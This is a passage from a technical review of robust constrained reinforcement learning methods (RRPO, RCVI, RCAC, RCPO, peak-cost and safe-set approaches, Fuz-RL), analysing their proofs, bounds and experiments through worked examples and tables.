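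The equal number of updates also helps to explain why EpiRC-PGS did so much worse here than in its own paper. In that paper's tests, on small random tasks with five constraints, it found feasible policies in every setting, but it had up to 10,000 updates per reward level, a hundred times as many as in the comparison with RNPG. On the two grid tasks, EpiRC-PGS ended with both less reward and more cost than RNPG, which is consistent with unfinished optimisation but not with a difficult trade-off between reward and cost. The comparison is good evidence that RNPG makes better use of a small number of updates, but it doesn't establish which method finds better policies at convergence. Neither team had an optimal value to compare with in the robust tasks.

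Ganguly and colleagues tuned the fixed scale $M$ by trying several values in River-swim, where larger values lowered both the reward and the cost. They say they chose 50 because it gave a feasible policy in every task. At $\gamma=0.99$, a scale of 50 guarantees only that an exact minimiser exceeds the budget by at most 2 (their proposition gives a bound of 4). Guaranteeing a violation below 0.1 would take a scale of 1,000, which would also make the reward steps twenty times smaller. Still, a scale of 50 worked in four tasks, whereas RPPG used scales from 10 to 50.

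### Repairing the constraint and remembering the best policy

RRPO, by Ma and colleagues, adapts CRPO, a 2021 algorithm for constrained problems with one known model. CRPO improves the reward while the policy meets its constraints and otherwise improves a violated constraint. Near the limit it alternates between the two, and at the end it returns a policy chosen at random from those that met the constraints during training. RRPO replaces the ordinary reward and constraint totals with worst-case totals and records the best reward reached so far.

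Let $\delta$ be a tolerance and $z$ the recorded reward level. At each iteration, RRPO evaluates the policy and does one of three things:

- If the worst-case cost exceeds $\beta+\delta$, it takes a step to reduce the cost.
- If the cost is acceptable but the worst-case reward is below $z-\delta$, it takes a step to raise the reward.
- If both are acceptable, it records the policy and sets $z$ to the policy's reward.

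As printed, the last case doesn't change the policy, so the learner would stop at its first success. The accompanying text describes the intended rule as CRPO's with a record added, so the learner keeps raising the reward. The steps have the same multiplicative form as RNPG's, but without the scale $M$.

Unlike the epigraph search, RRPO doesn't need to test whether a reward level is achievable, because its level only records what the learner has already achieved. In the machine task with a tolerance of 0.01, the best policy it can record has a guaranteed rest of 0.09 and a reward of 1.752. If the owner asks for a rest of 0.11, the tolerance lowers the actual requirement to 0.1, and RRPO can find the best stationary policy. When evaluations are noisy, keeping the best recorded policy favours policies whose reward was overestimated or whose cost was underestimated.

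Ma and colleagues first tested RRPO on a four-by-six grid where a short path to the target runs beside dangerous blocks and a longer one avoids them. Hitting a block or the boundary had a cost of 1, and the limit on the expected total cost was 0.2. In training, every move went as intended, but in the test, each move had a 20 percent chance of slipping. RRPO learned the longer path and CRPO learned the shorter one, which is risky when the agent slips.

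A second test used mountain car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Each step at a speed above 0.06 had a cost of 1, and the total cost was limited to 4. Both methods reached the goal under normal gravity. When gravity was 20 percent stronger, RRPO had a much lower cost. The result depended on the size of the uncertainty set. Ma and colleagues chose a radius of 0.0002 by hand from five candidates. Larger sets tended to make the policy too cautious, and smaller ones made it behave like the non-robust learner.

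The results of these two tests are averages over three random seeds, shown only as plots. Since CRPO ignores model errors, the results support using worst-case totals in a switching method. Neither test compares switching with RNPG or bisection.

### An error proportional to the width of the uncertainty set

The first version of the RRPO paper claimed that RRPO converges to the best feasible policy, but a discussion on the review site OpenReview exposed an error in the proof. Ma and colleagues thank Arnob Ghosh, a co-author of RNPG, and Toshinori Kitamura, the lead author of the bisection paper, for their comments.

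The proof tracks the distance between the current policy and the best one, averaged over states. With one known model, weighting states by how often the best policy visits them works for both reward and cost steps, so progress adds up across iterations. In the robust problem, the right weights depend on which worst-case model applies. The original proof replaced one set of weights with another in a way that fails when the advantage, the gain from switching to the best policy's actions, is negative.

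The corrected theorem adds the cost of this exchange. Let $c$ be the width of the uncertainty set, defined as the largest total-variation distance between two of its models for any state and action. After $T$ iterations, the expected gap to the best safe reward is at most

$$O\Big(\frac1{\sqrt T}\Big)+\frac{4\ell}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,c,$$

where $\ell$ measures how strongly the visit weights respond to a change of model. More training doesn't reduce the second term. The tolerance $\delta$ must be at least as large, so the same error can appear as a budget violation.

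This bound is useful only when the set is narrow. With $\ell=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the leftover term is $400c$, while no total can exceed 10, so the theorem guarantees nothing for sets wider than 0.025. In the first section's example, the set was still about twice that wide after ten thousand observations of every state-action pair.

A better proof could tighten the constant, but it couldn't remove the error, because RRPO also keeps the probability of pushing equal in A and B if it starts that way. Suppose the probability of reaching A can be anywhere in an interval of width $c$ around one half, and the budget allows 0.5 more cost than never pushing. The best reward that RRPO can guarantee is then below the best safe reward by

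$$c+\frac{c\,(1-c)}{1+c}.$$

The loss is 0.18 at a width of 0.1, 0.33 at 0.2, and 0.57 at the original width of 0.4. For narrow sets the loss is close to $2c$, so the error is proportional to the width, as in the corrected theorem. With other starting probabilities the loss may be smaller or larger, because training never changes the ratio between the odds of pushing in A and in B.

### The dispute over switching

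In an appendix, Ganguly and colleagues argue that a robust version of CRPO may have no finite-time guarantee. CRPO's proof relies on an identity for the difference between two policies' values, which holds only if both policies are evaluated under the same model. CRPO's implicit objective also jumps at the budget, where it switches from the reward to the violation, whereas $\Phi$ is continuous. As $M$ goes to infinity, RNPG becomes CRPO and loses its bound on the reward gap.

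The last point is only suggestive, because an upper bound can grow without limit even if the algorithm it describes works well. The corrected RRPO theorem resolves the objection about the identity by using an inequality that allows for different models, but this leaves some error. Robust switching is therefore guaranteed to get only within a neighbourhood of the best policy in finite time, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the uncertainty set. The A/B example confirms that the doubts about exact convergence were justified.

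But RNPG's theorem has no leftover error because it assumes that one policy is best from every state. In the A/B example, where that assumption fails, RNPG stops at a reward of 4.0, as RRPO does. Its continuous objective doesn't help because the problem is in the update.

RPPG keeps the visit weights, so it approaches the best policy in the A/B example if its steps are small enough. But it did worse than RNPG in the four experiments, earning less reward in three tasks and violating the constraint in River-swim. Like EpiRC-PGS, it follows the gradient of one total at a time and can get stuck where the terms of the maximum tie.

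## Policies that remember how much of the budget is left

Apart from the random choice of a policy at the start, every method so far produces a policy that depends only on the current state. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) showed that this restriction can lower the guaranteed reward even when the uncertainty set is rectangular. Its algorithm, robust constrained value iteration (RCVI), adds the unmet part of the constraint to the state and then works backwards from the end of the task. This makes dynamic programming usable again, but for a stricter constraint than the original.

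### A task in which memory pays

Ganguly and Ghosh write the constraint as a minimum on a useful quantity called utility, instead of a maximum on cost. In their example, the agent first passes through either a reward state, which gives one unit of reward, or a utility state, which gives one unit of utility. The designer knows only that the probability of the reward state is between 0.4 and 0.6. Both states lead to the same last state, where the agent chooses one more unit of either reward or utility. The worst-case utility must be at least 1.

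An agent with memory can take whichever of reward and utility it hasn't yet received, so every run ends with one unit of each under every model. No policy can guarantee more reward, because each run gives out two units in total and at least one of them, on average, must be utility.

A Markov policy can't depend on which state came first, so it takes the reward in the last state with some fixed probability $x$. If $p$ is the probability of the reward state, the total reward is $p+x$ and the total utility is $2-p-x$. Reward is lowest at $p=0.4$ and utility at $p=0.6$. The worst-case utility is therefore $1.4-x$, which must be at least 1, so $x$ is at most 0.4 and the guaranteed reward is at most 0.8.

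| Choice in the last state | Worst-case reward | Worst-case utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always reward | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Always utility | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Reward with probability 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Whichever is still missing | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The loss of 0.2 equals the width of the interval. If the designer knew $p$, setting $x=1-p$ would earn the full reward of 1 without any memory. In general, Markov policies are sufficient for a constrained problem with one known model and for a rectangular robust problem without a budget, so memory becomes necessary only when a problem combines a budget with an uncertain model. Choosing a Markov policy at random at the start doesn't help in this task, since both worst-case totals are linear in $x$.

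This happens because the weight of utility relative to reward depends on how likely a history is under each worst-case model, as described in the section on value iteration. The agent passes through the reward state with probability 0.6 under the model that is worst for utility and 0.4 under the model that is worst for reward, so a unit of utility collected after that state counts 1.5 times as much as a unit of reward. After the utility state, it counts two-thirds as much.

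### Putting the requirement into the state

RCVI works on tasks with a fixed number of steps, $H$, and adds up reward and utility without discounting. It keeps track of the remaining requirement $c$, which starts at the required utility $b$ and falls by the utility $g$ of each step:

$$c_1=b,\qquad c_{h+1}=c_h-g_h(s_h,a_h).$$

The augmented state is the pair $(s,c)$. At the end of the task, $-c$ is the surplus, or the shortfall if it is negative. The algorithm works backwards from there with two separate worst cases, and so avoids the mistake of combined value iteration:

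$$Q_r(s,c,a)=r(s,a)+\min_{p\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_r\big(s',c-g(s,a)\big),$$

$$Q_g(s,c,a)=\min_{p\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_g\big(s',c-g(s,a)\big).$$

In each augmented state, RCVI then chooses the action probabilities that maximise the average of $Q_r$ while keeping the average of $Q_g$ at zero or above. This is a linear program with a single constraint, so it has a solution that mixes at most two actions. If the agent still needed half a unit of utility in the last state of the example, it would take utility half the time.

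In the actual example, an agent that came through the reward state still needs one unit of utility. Taking utility meets that need exactly, while taking reward leaves a shortfall of 1, so the program picks utility. An agent that came through the utility state needs no more utility, so it takes the reward. One step earlier, both routes give a total reward of 1 with no shortfall, whatever their probabilities, and the algorithm has found the best policy.

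Dynamic programming failed earlier because the right action in a state depended on what had happened before. Here the state includes the remaining requirement, which summarizes the relevant part of the past, so a physical state with one unit still required and the same physical state with none required count as two different states.

RCVI estimates the nominal model using a simulator that can start from any state, which Ganguly and Ghosh call a generative model. For every step, state and action, it draws $N$ next states and uses their frequencies as the nominal probabilities. Because these estimates are slightly wrong, the linear program allows a small shortfall, which is larger when more steps remain. Without this allowance, estimation error could rule out the policy that the algorithm is supposed to match.

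### The price of a finer budget

When utility comes in whole units, the remaining requirement takes few values. Otherwise the algorithm has to round it to a grid. Each step can add a rounding error as large as the grid spacing, so a total error of $\epsilon$ over $H$ steps calls for a spacing of $\epsilon/H$. The requirement can lie anywhere between $-H$ and $H$, which makes about $2H^2/\epsilon$ levels. (The 2025 version of the paper gives $2H/\epsilon$, too low by a factor of $H$.)

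A task of 1,000 steps with an error of 100, a tenth of the largest possible total, requires 20,000 levels. With six states, the algorithm would solve 120 million small linear programs, plus two worst-case problems for every action in each program. The algorithm must track a separate remaining requirement for each additional constraint, so the levels multiply. Two constraints would require 400 million combinations per state.

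However, the grid adds almost nothing to the number of samples needed. The remaining requirement changes by a known amount after each action, so only the physical transition is uncertain, and the same $N$ samples can be used for every level.

### A constraint on the average and a requirement in every state

The original constraint limits an average, so a run with high utility can make up for one with low utility. RCVI mostly prevents this because it imposes the requirement separately in each augmented state.

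In a second task, a fair coin decides between two states. One gives two units of utility and ends the task. In the other, the agent takes one unit of either reward or utility. The worst-case utility must again be at least 1. A Markov policy that takes the reward meets this constraint, because the two units in the other state bring the average utility to 1, and it earns an average reward of 0.5. Under RCVI, the agent still needs one unit of utility when it reaches the choice, so it has to take utility and earns no reward. RCVI therefore beats the best Markov policy by 0.2 in the first task but loses to it by 0.5 in this one.

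The 2025 version of the paper treated the two problems as equivalent. In an appendix, Ganguly and Ghosh tried to prove that the remaining requirement is all the memory an agent needs for the average constraint. They take any policy that uses the full history, average its action probabilities over the histories that lead to the same augmented state, and conclude that the averaged policy has the same worst-case reward and utility. But the average depends on how likely each history is, which depends on the transition model. Reward and utility can have different worst-case models, and then no single average preserves both totals.

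The proof fails and its conclusion is also false, as a longer version of the first task shows. Before the agent reaches the reward or utility state, it receives one unit of utility if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and the required utility rises to 1.5. If the agent remembers which state it passed, it can still collect whichever of reward or utility that state didn't give, which guarantees a reward of 1 and a utility of 1.5. If it sees only the remaining requirement, it can't distinguish heads followed by the reward state from tails followed by the utility state, because it has collected one unit of utility either way. It can then guarantee a reward of at most 0.9.

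The 2025 algorithm doesn't find a safe policy in this task. Ignoring its small allowance for estimation error, it returns a policy with a worst-case utility of 1.15. After tails and the reward state, the agent is 1.5 units short of the required utility and can earn only one more. When the requirement can't be met, this version of the algorithm maximises reward alone, so the agent gives up that last unit too. Ganguly and Ghosh argued that such states would be very rare, but here they occur in 20 to 30 percent of runs.

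Ganguly and Ghosh's revised version drops the equivalence. They now claim only that RCVI matches policies that reach the required utility on every possible run, including policies that use the whole history. Their argument seems sound. Each action of such a policy leads only to augmented states from which the requirement can still be met. The linear program therefore allows that action, and the program's solution earns at least as much worst-case reward as the policy. The solution also satisfies the original average constraint. They leave open how to match the best policy for that constraint, which they consider computationally difficult.

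So RCVI solves neither problem exactly. Its policy can get more reward than the best policy that is safe on every run, because the linear program still averages over the agent's own randomisation and later chance events. But it can get less reward than the best policy that satisfies the constraint on average, because RCVI uses the surplus at each state to increase the reward from that state, even where an earlier decision could have used that surplus to gain more.

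The strictness of the new comparison depends on the uncertainty set. A total-variation set lets the adversary move a little probability to any state, so a policy in the comparison has to reach the required utility even after the least plausible jump. In many tasks no policy can do that, which makes the guarantee vacuous. Kullback–Leibler sets are less demanding because the adversary can only use transitions that the nominal model already allows.

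### When the adversary also has a memory

The robust recursion lets the adversary switch models at every step, which doesn't change the best achievable value when there is no budget (see the first section). But when a policy remembers how much of the budget is left, whether the adversary can switch models can determine whether that policy is safe.

Suppose a fair coin flip is followed by a second event, whose outcome is X with some probability $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and Y otherwise. A policy receives one unit of utility for heads and X, or for tails and Y. For any fixed $p$, its expected utility is $0.5p+0.5(1-p)=0.5$. An adversary that sees the coin can choose $p=0.4$ after heads and $p=0.6$ after tails, which lowers the expected utility to 0.4. If the policy must achieve an expected utility of at least 0.5, it meets this requirement under every fixed model but can fail when the model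 changes with the history.

Ganguly and Ghosh define the problem with an adversary that can react to the history. This is hard to avoid if they want a recursion, because the set of models for the augmented states is rectangular only if the adversary may pick a different model for each level of the remaining requirement. A policy that meets the constraint against this adversary also meets it under every fixed model in the set. If the true model is unknown but fixed, however, the agent may give up reward to protect against switches that never happen.

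### How many samples the guarantee needs

With $S$ states and $A$ actions, RCVI needs on the order of

$$\frac{S\,A\,H^5}{\epsilon^2}$$

samples, up to logarithmic factors, to come within $\epsilon$ of the comparison policies' reward and to miss the required utility by at most $\epsilon$. The power of $H$ comes from how errors build up. Totals can be as large as $H$, so $N$ samples estimate one worst-case backup to within about $H/\sqrt N$. Over $H$ steps the errors can add up to $H^2/\sqrt N$, and keeping this below $\epsilon$ takes $N=H^4/\epsilon^2$ samples. The algorithm needs that many for each state and action at each of the $H$ steps.

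This sample bound has the same order as a known bound for robust problems without a constraint, so adding the constraint doesn't raise the order of the number of samples needed, though it may require more computation. The easier comparison helps, because nobody has shown that the best policy for the average constraint can be learned with as few samples.

For Kullback–Leibler sets, the 2025 version's bound also contains the factor $1/(\rho\zeta)^2$, where $\rho$ is the radius of the set and $\zeta$ is the smallest nonzero nominal probability. At $\rho=0.05$ and $\zeta=0.1$, this factor is 40,000. It grows without limit as the set shrinks to a single model. A smaller set should make the problem easier, so the factor is probably an artefact of the proof.

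Arnob Ghosh presented an earlier sample bound at the Reinforcement Learning Conference's *Reinforcement Learning Safety Workshop* (2024). It has the same dependence on $\epsilon$, but it assumes a policy-optimisation oracle, a subroutine that returns the best policy for a given objective. Ganguly and Ghosh now call this assumption generally impractical. RCVI replaces the oracle with backups and linear programs that are each quick to compute.

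The earlier method also searches only Markov policies. Even with a perfect oracle, it would get a reward of 0.8 in the task where memory helps, but it could get 0.5 in the coin task, where RCVI gets nothing. The newer bound is therefore more usable, but not stronger in every respect.

Ganguly and Ghosh originally called their result the first sample-complexity guarantee for robust constrained problems, but their revision claims only that it is the first without an oracle. Bossens and Nitanda's 2025 paper on mirror descent also bounds the number of samples, though under much stronger assumptions. The theorem for RNPG, by Ganguly and colleagues, bounds the number of policy updates rather than samples.

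### Tests on River-swim and Garnet

The 2025 experiments compared RCVI with RNPG and a robust version of CRPO, the switching method behind RRPO, using Kullback–Leibler sets with radii of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The first task was river-swim, with its usual six islands and two actions and a cost budget of 4. The second was a random Garnet problem with 10 states, 5 actions and a budget of 15.

In River-swim, both competing methods started over budget and took nearly 500 iterations to get within it. RCVI stayed within the budget throughout and settled after about 50 iterations. Over those iterations, its worst-case reward rose from about 0.24, the value of choosing actions at random. In Garnet, Ganguly and Ghosh report that RCVI converged at least 15 times faster than the other methods. They describe its policy there as feasible throughout training but also mention occasional jumps over the budget,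 which is inconsistent.

Iteration counts are a poor way to compare these methods because their iterations do different work. RCVI's main loop goes backwards through the steps of the task and handles every level of the remaining budget at each step, while an iteration of RNPG or CRPO evaluates and updates a whole policy. The paper doesn't report running times or total sample counts for the three methods, so the tenfold advantage in River-swim may not hold for running time or sample count.

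The listed settings also fall far short of what the theory requires. The experiments used 1,000 samples and a grid of 10 budget levels in River-swim and 20 in Garnet. With the listed horizon of 1,000 steps, an error of 100 would require the 20,000 budget levels calculated above and, ignoring constants, about 100 million samples for each step, state and action.

The River-swim budget of 4 also cannot apply to a plain total over 1,000 steps. At each step, the swimmer leaves the only cost-free island with probability 0.4 and returns to it with probability at most 0.3, so it spends at least four-sevenths of its time on islands that cost 0.01 or more per step. Even in the nominal model, 1,000 steps would therefore cost at least 5.7. The plotted costs must be measured some other way, perhaps as a discounted total or over a shorter task.

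In River-swim, all three methods reached about the same worst-case reward, though RCVI did slightly better at the smallest radius. RNPG and CRPO use no memory, so remembering the budget apparently helped little or not at all in this task.

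## Neural networks and continuous control

Most of the methods so far compute a worst case for every state and action. A walking robot has infinitely many states, so the learner rarely sees the same one twice. For each action it usually gets a single next state, drawn from the nominal model, so it can't sort the possible next states by value as the total-variation update does. R3C got alternative next states from extra simulators, but other methods have to approximate the worst case from nominal samples alone. The guarantees also weaken, because the contraction argument applies to an exact update of every state. Fitting a neural network to a few samples changes its estimates in many other states, and the errors can grow from one update to the next.

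### A penalty on the critic's weights

Ganguly and colleagues extend RNPG to neural networks with a formula that needs only nominal samples. It measures the distance between two distributions with an integral probability metric, the largest difference between their expectations over a chosen class of functions $\mathcal F$:

$$d_{\mathcal F}(p,q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\,(p\cdot f-q\cdot f).$$

Suppose the critic is linear, $v(s)=w\cdot\psi(s)$, where $\psi(s)$ lists features of the state, such as a cart's position and a pole's angle, and its first entry is always 1. Let $\mathcal F$ contain all linear functions of these features whose weight vector has length at most 1. The distance is then the length of the difference between the two distributions' average features. With a radius of $\rho$, the adversary can shift the average features of the next state by at most $\rho$ in any direction.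 Cost rises fastest when the shift points along the critic's weights, so

$$\max_{p\in\mathcal U(s,a)}p\cdot v_c=\bar p\cdot v_c+\rho\,\lVert w_{2:d}\rVert.$$

The learner subtracts the penalty for reward and adds it for cost. The penalty excludes the first weight because the first feature can't shift. If the other two weights are 3 and 4, they form a vector of length 5, so a radius of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the expected next cost. The formula overstates the worst case if no distribution has exactly the shifted feature averages.

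The penalty is the same for every state and action, so it doesn't favour actions that are safer under other physics. If a linear critic fits exactly and $\gamma=0.9$, adding 0.5 to the expected next cost raises the policy's total cost by $0.9\times0.5/0.1=4.5$ from every starting state. The critic's first weight absorbs the whole increase, and the differences between actions stay as they were under the nominal model. The penalty therefore works like lowering the budget by 4.5. A neural critic with an output bias can absorb the constant in the same way. The actor's update also omits how changing the policy alters the length of $w$, which an exact gradient of the worst-case total would include.

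The resulting algorithm, robust constrained actor-critic (RCAC), applies RNPG's switching rule to the two critics' estimates. As described, each step trains only the critic for the total that step is improving, so the other critic's estimate can become outdated as the policy changes.

Ganguly and colleagues tested RCAC on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing left or right. At each step they added a random number between 0 and 0.04 to the next state. The cost limit was 200.

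| Learner | Average return | Average cost | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCAC | 494.8 | 177.8 | 5,976 s |
| RCAC with natural gradient | 495.0 | 198.0 | 7,175 s |
| Robust CRPO | 488.1 | 213.5 | 4,276 s |
| Not robust | 495.2 | 294.6 | 6,816 s |
| EpiRC-PGS | 114.8 | 53.8 | 24,029 s |

Both versions of RCAC stayed within the limit with almost no loss of return. The low cost of EpiRC-PGS doesn't count in its favor, since it never learned to complete an episode. The robust learners trained with noisy next states and the non-robust one did not, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the noise. The noise was never negative, so it always pushed in the same direction. The number of random seeds isn't reported, and Ganguly and colleagues leave a convergence guarantee for neural networks to future work.

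### Limiting the change at every update

A trust-region method allows only small changes to the policy, so that estimates made for the current policy remain usable. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, extend this idea to robust constrained problems. They require a minimum utility, which becomes a cost budget when the signs are reversed. Each update of their algorithm, Robust Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), has two steps. The first raises the reward:

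$$\max_\pi\ \sum_s d_r(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,A_r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{s\sim d_r}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)(s)\big]\le\delta.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy, and the advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is how much more future reward action $a$ brings than that policy's average in state $s$. The second step takes the result, $\pi_{k+1/2}$, and changes it as little as possible to meet the budget:

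$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb E_{s\sim d_r}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{k+1/2})(s)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c^+(\pi_k)+\sum_s d_c(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,A_c(s,a)\le\beta.$$

The first step uses the worst-case model for reward, and the budget in the second step uses the worst-case model for cost.

In the A/B example, RCPO with small steps approaches the best safe policy, which RNPG and RRPO miss. Its first step raises the odds of pushing in A and B equally. Its second step must reduce a cost weighted by $d_c$ while keeping the policy change, weighted by $d_r$, small. It therefore lowers the log-odds in proportion to $d_c/d_r$, which is $7/3$ in A and $3/7$ in B, so it reduces pushing mainly in A. RCPO also stays near the best stationary policy in the task with the running and resting machine, because it never rewards surplus safety.

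When the states can't be listed, RCPO has to search for the two worst-case models. It describes the next state with a parametric model, such as a mixture of Gaussians, and adjusts the parameters by gradient descent. The theory assumes that this search comes within $\epsilon$ of the true worst case. Sun and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that a large enough network can represent the worst-case model. However, gradient descent may not find that model, and if the search stops short, it underestimates the worst-case cost and makes policies look safer than they are.

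Their main theorem bounds the damage from a single update. If the current policy is within the budget, the worst-case reward falls by at most

$$\frac{M}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{2\sqrt A}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{2\gamma e}{1-\gamma}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $M$ is the largest ratio between the policy's visit weights under two models in the set, and $e$ is the largest average advantage of the new policy in any state. The bound on the violation has the same form, with a 3 in place of the first 2 and an extra $\epsilon$. Sun and colleagues describe the first result as guaranteed reward improvement, but it only limits the loss. With four actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $M=1$ and $e=0$, the bound is $4{,}000\sqrt{\delta/2}$. No total can exceed 10 here, so the bound is informative only if $\delta$ is below about 0.00001. With continuous actions, $A$ is infinite and the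 theorem guarantees nothing.

Experiments on three small tasks, each run five times, compared RCPO with a non-robust projection method and with robust value iteration that ignored the constraint. Only RCPO met the constraint in the gambling and frozen-lake tasks, while all three methods met it in the chain task. In a fourth task, Point Gather, a simulated robot collects objects under a safety constraint. Under Gaussian noise, RCPO satisfied the constraint and earned much more reward than two non-robust trust-region methods. None of these tests included another method designed for both robustness and constraints.

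### Limiting the peak cost

A budget on total cost treats one severe violation like many mild ones. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit the highest cost in a run instead. For a fixed policy and model they define

$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[(1-\gamma)\,c(s,a)+\gamma\max\big\{c(s,a),\ p\cdot V\big\}\Big],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the next state. With $\gamma$ close to 1 and no randomness, this is the run's peak cost. The robust version adds a penalty on the critic's weights, as in RCAC.

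With random transitions, the recursion can understate even the average peak, because it averages over next states before taking the maximum. Suppose the current cost is 0.5 and the future peak is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The peak of the whole run is then 0.5 or 1, with an average of 0.75. At $\gamma=1$, the recursion first averages the future peak to 0.5, then gives $\max\{0.5,0.5\}=0.5$.

A constraint on the expected peak can also create a duality gap with a single known model. In the example that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues give, the agent can stop, for a reward of 4 and no cost, or continue, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9 and the budget is 0.4. If the agent stops with probability $q$ at each step, its expected peak is $(1-q)/2$, so it has to stop with probability at least 0.2, and the best stationary policy earns 25.7. The dual value is 64.8. (Their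 proof subtracts the penalty where it should add it, which makes the multiplier $-152$ instead of 152 but leaves the dual value unchanged.)

The gap arises because the agent doesn't remember whether it has already continued. Continuing once brings the peak to 0.5, and continuing again doesn't raise it. An agent that remembers this can continue with probability 0.8 at the first step and, if it does, continue forever, which earns the full 64.8. Under either policy, however, 80 percent of runs have a peak of 0.5, above the budget of 0.4. A limit on the expected peak therefore doesn't rule out the single large violations that motivated it.

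Mukhopadhyay and colleagues avoid multipliers by using RNPG's fixed-scale maximum with the peak cost instead of the total cost. They train the policy with PPO, a standard method that limits how much each update changes the policy. In their version of Cartpole, the safe region extends 1 unit either side of the centre. Outside it, the cost is the cart's distance from the centre. The budget is 2, so a cart 1.9 units from the centre is outside the safe region but still meets the constraint. They trained with random changes in gravity and tested with changes four times as large. The robust learner had a peak cost of zero. The same method trained without perturbations also stayed within the budget, while a multiplier-based learner exceeded it.

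The second test was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a cost for any joint torque above 0.5 and a budget of 0.1. This constraint is a weak test of robustness because the torques are the policy's own actions, and clipping them at 0.6 would satisfy it under any physics. The robust learner earned the highest return under random gravity, although the changes were smaller than those in its training. The scale in the objective was 25 in Cartpole and 30,000 in HalfCheetah, so it apparently needed tuning. The paper gives results only as plots and does not report the number of seeds.

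### Staying in a safe set

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, require safety at every step, against an adversary that disturbs the system. A function $h(x)$ gives the safety margin in state $x$ and is negative if the state is unsafe. A non-negative margin isn't enough. A car two metres from a wall hasn't crashed, but it may be going too fast to stop. The safety value therefore records the lowest margin still to come:

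$$Q_h(x,u,a)=\min\Big\{h(x),\ \max_{u'}\min_{a'}Q_h(x',u',a')\Big\},$$

where $u$ is the agent's action, $a$ is the disturbance and $x'$ is the next state. States from which the agent can keep this value at zero or above form the robust invariant set. From any of them, some policy remains safe forever whatever the disturbances.

This recursion isn't a contraction, so Li and colleagues multiply the right-hand side by a discount factor $\gamma_h$ and add $(1-\gamma_h)h(x)$. The peak-cost recursion uses the same device with the signs reversed. The discount factor has to be close to 1. If a state has a margin of 1 but leads unavoidably to a permanent margin of $-0.05$, its value at $\gamma_h=0.9$ is $0.1-0.045=0.055$, so the algorithm would classify it as safe. At $\gamma_h=0.99$, the value is correctly negative.

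Inside the safe set, the agent may take only actions that keep it in the set under every disturbance. Among these, it maximises worst-case reward with an ordinary robust recursion. Outside the set, it tries to reduce the violation. Li and colleagues prove that alternating between a safety policy and a task policy finds the best policy of each kind in finite systems whose next state is fully determined by the state, action and disturbance.

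Dynamic programming suits this constraint because the constraint applies on every run. Safety on one branch can't offset a violation on another, so the agent needs no Lagrange multiplier for the cost and no state-visitation weights. The worst disturbance for reward can still differ from the worst one for safety, but the algorithm handles reward and safety one after the other. A limit on the expected peak cost lacks this advantage because it averages over runs. Limiting the peak cost to $\beta$ on every run would be a safe-set constraint with $h=\beta-c$.

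The drawback of this approach is its strictness. Under a contamination set, the adversary can send the agent to any state, so if one unsafe state exists, no state is safe. The approach therefore needs disturbances with known limits. With continuous states, the algorithm also has to learn the boundary of the safe set. The convergence theorem doesn't cover the neural version, dually robust actor-critic, which uses two adversary networks and a third network that assigns a multiplier to each state.

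### Weighting perturbations by severity

Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuz-RL*, look for a middle way between average and worst-case planning. Their learner adds Gaussian noise of increasing strength to the state, usually at ten levels, and computes the critics' average value at each level over five samples. A small network assigns weights to the levels, and a rule from fuzzy measure theory gives the weight of a group:

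$$m(A\cup B)=m(A)+m(B)+\kappa\,m(A)\,m(B).$$

When $\kappa$ is positive, the joint weight of several disturbances exceeds the sum of their separate weights. The Choquet integral then averages the values using these non-additive weights. For example, two levels with weights of 0.3 each need $\kappa\approx4.4$ for their joint weight to be 1. If their reward values are 10 and 6, the integral gives the higher value its own weight of 0.3 and the lower value the remaining 0.7, so the result is 7.2. The plain average is 8 and the worst case is 6.

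Wan and colleagues prove that their problem is equivalent to the robust constrained one, but the proof assumes that the weights allow the worst-case model. In the example, that model puts all the weight on the level with value 6, but the other level always gets at least 0.3. The assumption fails whenever a level with a better value has a positive weight, and their network gives every level a weight of at least 0.0001. Their experiment on a simple moving object also counts against equivalence, since the fuzzy method earned 2.17 times as much as a worst-case method.

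It is also unclear how pessimistic the tested learner was. The main text says that the weights pass through a softmax, so they add up to 1. This forces $\kappa$ to be zero and reduces the Choquet integral to a plain weighted average. The appendix mentions a sigmoid instead, which allows a positive $\kappa$. The printed formula for reward also sorts the values in the opposite order, which would give an optimistic 8.8 in the example.

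The main experiments covered four simulated tasks, with ten seeds and ten episodes each. A quadrotor or a cart with a pole had to hold its position or follow a path. Wan and colleagues added their method to three existing safe learners and disturbed the observations, the actions or the physical parameters. The table shows the results for changed physical parameters, with return followed by the proportion of constraint violations. PPOL is a multiplier-based version of PPO, and RAMU is an earlier robust safe method.

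| Task | PPOL | Fuz-RL with PPOL | RAMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, hold | 87; 0.27 | 93; 0.22 | 86; 0.20 |
| Cart, follow | 91; 0.21 | 112; 0.22 | 79; 0.14 |
| Quadrotor, hold | 142; 0.28 | 156; 0.13 | 120; 0.17 |
| Quadrotor, follow | 203; 0.58 | 194; 0.38 | 123; 0.31 |

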